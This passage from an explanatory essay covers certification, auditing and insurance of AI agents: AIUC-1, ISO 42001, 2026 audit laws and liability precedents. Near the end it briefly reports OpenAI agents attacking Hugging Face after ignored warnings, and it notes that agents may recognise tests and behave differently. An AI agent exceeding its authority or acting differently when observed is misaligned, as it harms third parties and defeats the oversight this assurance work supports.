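3. The company decides which of its AI systems the certificate will cover.
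4. The assessor first reviews the company's documents and then checks whether its controls work in practice.
5. The assessor issues a certificate for three years and returns every year for a surveillance audit, as Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains.
6. The certificate lapses if the company doesn't renew it, and the assessor can withdraw it earlier if the company stops meeting the requirements.

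This procedure certifies an organisation, so it can show that a supplier investigates complaints about its refund agent, but not that the agent refunds the right people. Tests of the underlying model don't show that either, because the same model can be harmless in one shop and dangerous in another that gives it wider permissions.

Certifying the agent itself is more useful but still incomplete, because each shop that buys it may set different payment limits. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, therefore distinguishes certification, which shows that something met stated criteria, from "deployment-specific assurance", an independent assessment of whether the controls suit a particular use and work there. A careful shop would want both the supplier's certificate and a check of its own settings.

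### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. The July 2026 version has 51 active requirements, some of them optional.

| Group | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Prevent the agent from exceeding its authorised privileges |
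| Safety | 12 | Test the agent before deployment |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of the agent's actions |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks |

The four requirements in the reliability group cover only invented answers and unsafe tool calls. Two require companies to prevent these problems, and two require outside testing for them at least every three months. None of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate or covers whether an agent gives the same result on repeated runs.

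AIUC explains its method using the example of a refund agent that might make an unauthorised payment. The auditor would look for settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, limits on its transactions, and records of its tool calls. Testers would then try to make the agent exceed its authority or read restricted data. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so a certified agent may not have it. The company that uses the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

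AIUC-1 also tells companies to define which changes need approval, and gives a 10% change in test performance as an example. That threshold would be too lax for many agents. If a refund agent's error rate rose from 1% to 5%, it would make five times as many mistakes, but its success rate would fall only from 99% to 95%.

A company seeking certification first chooses which agent to have assessed. If it has several, it usually starts with the riskiest, according to Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited. The auditor then examines the controls, including production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation. Sensiba says the agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC runs those technical tests itself, reviews the auditor's findings and issues the certificate. BSI also offers the operational part of the audit through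 its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Auditors return every year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

Intercom holds an AIUC-1 certificate for Fin, its customer-service agent. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* fairly describes the scheme as a structured way for buyers to judge whether a company has tested and managed its agent's risks. Resisting thousands of attacks is useful evidence of an agent's security, but weak evidence of how often it mishandles ordinary requests.

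### Who checks AIUC

The most useful independent assessment is *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser. He considers the certificate useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents but has doubts about the scheme's structure.

AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which one to have certified. A supplier could get an agent with few tools certified and then advertise the certificate beside a more powerful version. AIUC did propose a definition, but for the Financial Stability Board's glossary.

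The supplier also chooses its auditor. Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" work have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on a service company's controls. AIUC accredits its own assessors, whereas an outside body accredits them in the ISO scheme.

Zeltser's biggest concern is that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that hold them. He cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them.

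AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. The episode notes for Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a Schellman representative, add that the insurance is tied to Lloyd's of London and that an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or fails.

The insurance argument has some force, since rating agencies didn't have to compensate investors whenever a highly rated security failed. But its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays. If other insurers pay most of it, AIUC mainly risks its reputation and future sales. The incentive is also weaker for certified agents whose owners don't buy the insurance. A pass-or-fail test doesn't remove the conflict either, because AIUC runs the test.

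AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in third-party assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

### How insurance could reward reliability

Insurers have supported product testing before. In 1894 an American engineer, William Merrill, founded what became Underwriters Laboratories with backing from insurers, who wanted to know which electrical equipment might start fires.

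The same incentive could work for agents. Suppose an agent causes an average of $500,000 in losses a year, and its owner has to pay for all of them. An insurer might charge $700,000 a year to cover the claims, its own costs and a profit. If better controls halved the losses, the premium at the same markup would fall to $350,000, so the owner would gain from spending $150,000 on those controls.

But liability insurance covers only what the owner legally owes. If victims can recover a fifth of their losses, halving the losses saves the owner only $70,000 in premiums, so the controls are no longer worth buying. Insurance can therefore strengthen the incentive that liability creates, but can't replace it.

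Insurers can also influence behaviour through exclusions, which are losses a policy doesn't cover. A policy might exclude damage to a live database that had no tested backup, or payments an agent made after an untested update. A deductible, the part of each loss that the agent's owner pays, gives the owner a reason to stay careful after buying cover. But a broad exclusion may leave victims without compensation if the owner can't pay.

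### Why agents are hard to insure

An insurer needs to know how often agents fail and how much each failure costs. Ten past claims from similar agents are a weak basis for a price, because the expected number over a similar period could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18. One very large claim could also cost more than the other nine combined.

Correlated failures are a more serious problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. On average, it would pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is only about 0.15%, so the insurer can plan for bad years.

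Now suppose every company uses the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a bad update will cause all 1,000 losses at once. The average payout is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. It would need to hold far more capital, limit its total payout or insure companies that use different models. Insuring companies with different models helps less if those models share weaknesses.

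An insurance premium becomes outdated when the agent changes without the insurer's knowledge. An insurer may assess an agent that can pay up to $100, and the owner may later raise the limit to $5,000. The supplier may also replace the model. Insurers can require customers to report such changes, but many customers won't know about every update.

In its submission, AIUC suggests that financial institutions and authorities track the number and value of the transactions an agent can start, how many institutions depend on the same model, and how long it takes to detect and reverse mistakes. Insurers could use these figures to set prices and limit their exposure to any one model.

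### What insurers sell

Besides AIUC's cover for certified agents, several companies insure AI more generally. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold cover since 2018 that pays when an AI system performs below an agreed level. Armilla, a Canadian company, introduced a policy through Lloyd's in 2025 for claims that arise when AI underperforms. For example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% when the insurer assessed it to 85% later, the policy could pay for the resulting losses.

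This kind of insurance suits a gradual, measurable decline in performance. It may not help much with a single catastrophic action, since an agent can delete a database while its average performance remains excellent.

Other insurers are withdrawing from the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company with ordinary liability insurance should therefore check whether its policy still covers an agent's mistakes. Insurers rarely publish their prices and claims for AI, so outsiders can't tell whether companies with reliable agents pay less.

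### The audit measures of 2026

Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026, and the White House agreed on a voluntary scheme with six AI companies. None of these measures requires a deployed agent to reach a minimum level of reliability.

| Measure | What it examines | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether large developers follow the law's rules for managing catastrophic risk | Compulsory, with fines |
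| California SB 813 | Whether an auditor has the expertise and independence for a state designation | Voluntary for AI companies and auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors' independence, transparency and integrity | State law for auditors, with no performance requirement for agents |
| White House accord | Whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Voluntary |

Illinois has the strongest measure, a law the governor signed on 6 July that makes it the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold at more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Annual audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, according to Wilson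 Sonsini.

DLA Piper (2026) adds that auditors must have suitable experience and access to all the material they need. They cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the public gets a summary and an edited report within 30 days, according to the technology reseller Carahsoft. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

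Cooley (2026) sees the law as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work. A developer's safety framework must cover the risks of using frontier models internally (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so an auditor could ask whether staff act on warnings like the ones OpenAI missed before its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the developer writes its own framework, and the audit won't measure how often a customer's refund agent pays the wrong person.

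California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. SB 813 gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set up a procedure for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 as a voluntary framework, according to the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire such an auditor to develop or use AI, and publishing the criteria doesn't mean the state endorses any product.

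SB 813 could still become useful for agents. Its criteria concern an auditor's ability to assess AI systems "in operation", so a designated auditor could examine a deployed agent if a company asked. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, which should make it easier for that company to find an auditor.

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. Its four layers are technical controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Companies are expected to ensure their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways, a commitment that applies directly to agents. But as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or single testing method, so two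 companies could both report a successful audit after very different tests.

Other governments may go further. DLA Piper describes a federal discussion draft that would have the government license and oversee the auditors of large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

### Certificates that go out of date

A certificate describes a product as it was when the assessor examined it. If a supplier replaces an agent's model six times a year, quarterly tests can cover at most four of the six versions.

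More frequent tests are not enough, because a supplier that knows when a test is coming can prepare. The German assessor TÜV Rheinland visited the French breast-implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, while PIP was secretly filling implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that such assessors had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem.

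Agents are easier than factories to check without warning. A tester can open an ordinary customer account with a shop, make real purchases, ask its agent for refunds and compare the results with its policy. The supplier can't prepare for those requests, and the agent is less likely to recognise the test and behave differently.

A change in the agent should also affect its certificate. AIUC recommends reassessment after material changes, limited to the affected parts if the company can show the rest is unchanged. It also suggests recording whether an agent is approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. A public page showing that status and the exact version tested would be more useful to buyers than a badge with a date.

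### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

SB 813 allows an auditor to charge the company it assesses, but not to make the fee depend on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen group of factories. Auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

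The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than an agent's conduct. But the experiment suggests that companies can keep funding audits without choosing the auditor. A certification scheme for agents could collect fees from suppliers, assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

Another option is for insurers to jointly fund a laboratory that tests AI agents. American car insurers fund a similar body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which buys most of the cars it crash-tests from dealers and publishes the ratings. Sharing a laboratory would avoid relying on one company to write the standard, run the tests and sell the insurance.

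### Buyers who expect a guarantee

Buyers may assume that a certified agent is safe for any use. AIUC says that neither certification nor assurance implies a guarantee, but a customer who sees only the badge won't read that disclaimer.

An organisation can also be sued over a misleading seal of approval. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman in California slipped while wearing new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. The court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, although the publisher hadn't made or sold the shoes.

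Public assessment reports would help by showing what the assessor tested and what failed. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data an AIUC-1 audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also recommends looking closely at the tests for safety and society, where a company can sometimes satisfy a requirement with documents alone. Large buyers can make these checks, but most consumers can't. A short statement such as "tested for refunds up to $100, not for account changes" would be more useful to them.

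### Voluntary standards in court

Courts may hold a company accountable for ignoring a standard it never adopted. In negligence cases, they often consider what others in the industry do when deciding whether the defendant took reasonable care.

In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a New York tenant was badly cut when the glass door of his bathtub broke. Landlords had commonly installed safety glass for years. New York's highest court held that a jury could treat this practice as evidence of reasonable care, but also had to consider whether the practice itself was reasonable. Similarly, if most suppliers limit the payments their AI refund agents can make because a standard recommends it, a victim could cite that practice as evidence against a supplier that set no limit.

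Following common practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Tugs were not generally equipped with radios, but the court still found these two unseaworthy, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an affordable precaution. The judge, Learned Hand, later proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. By that test, a company that refuses to spend $150,000 to prevent an expected $250,000 of harm looks careless, whatever its competitors do.

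SB 813 similarly makes an audit under a standard identified through the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This seems the right balance, because complete protection would weaken the incentive to prevent failures that the audit missed, while ignoring audits would give companies less reason to pay for them.

How much an audit helps in court should depend on what it covered. A certificate for an agent that could refund up to $100 is weak evidence of care if the owner later raised the limit to $5,000 without having the agent tested again. A certificate is also largely irrelevant if the assessor tested only the agent's resistance to attacks and the loss came from an ordinary mistake.

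Business customers can write a standard into their contracts instead of waiting for a court to decide what reasonable care means. The contract can also specify the version tested, the maximum error rate and the supplier's duty to report changes. If the supplier breaks those terms, the customer can claim for breach of contract without proving negligence. People harmed by an agent they didn't buy usually have no such contract and must rely on negligence or consumer law.
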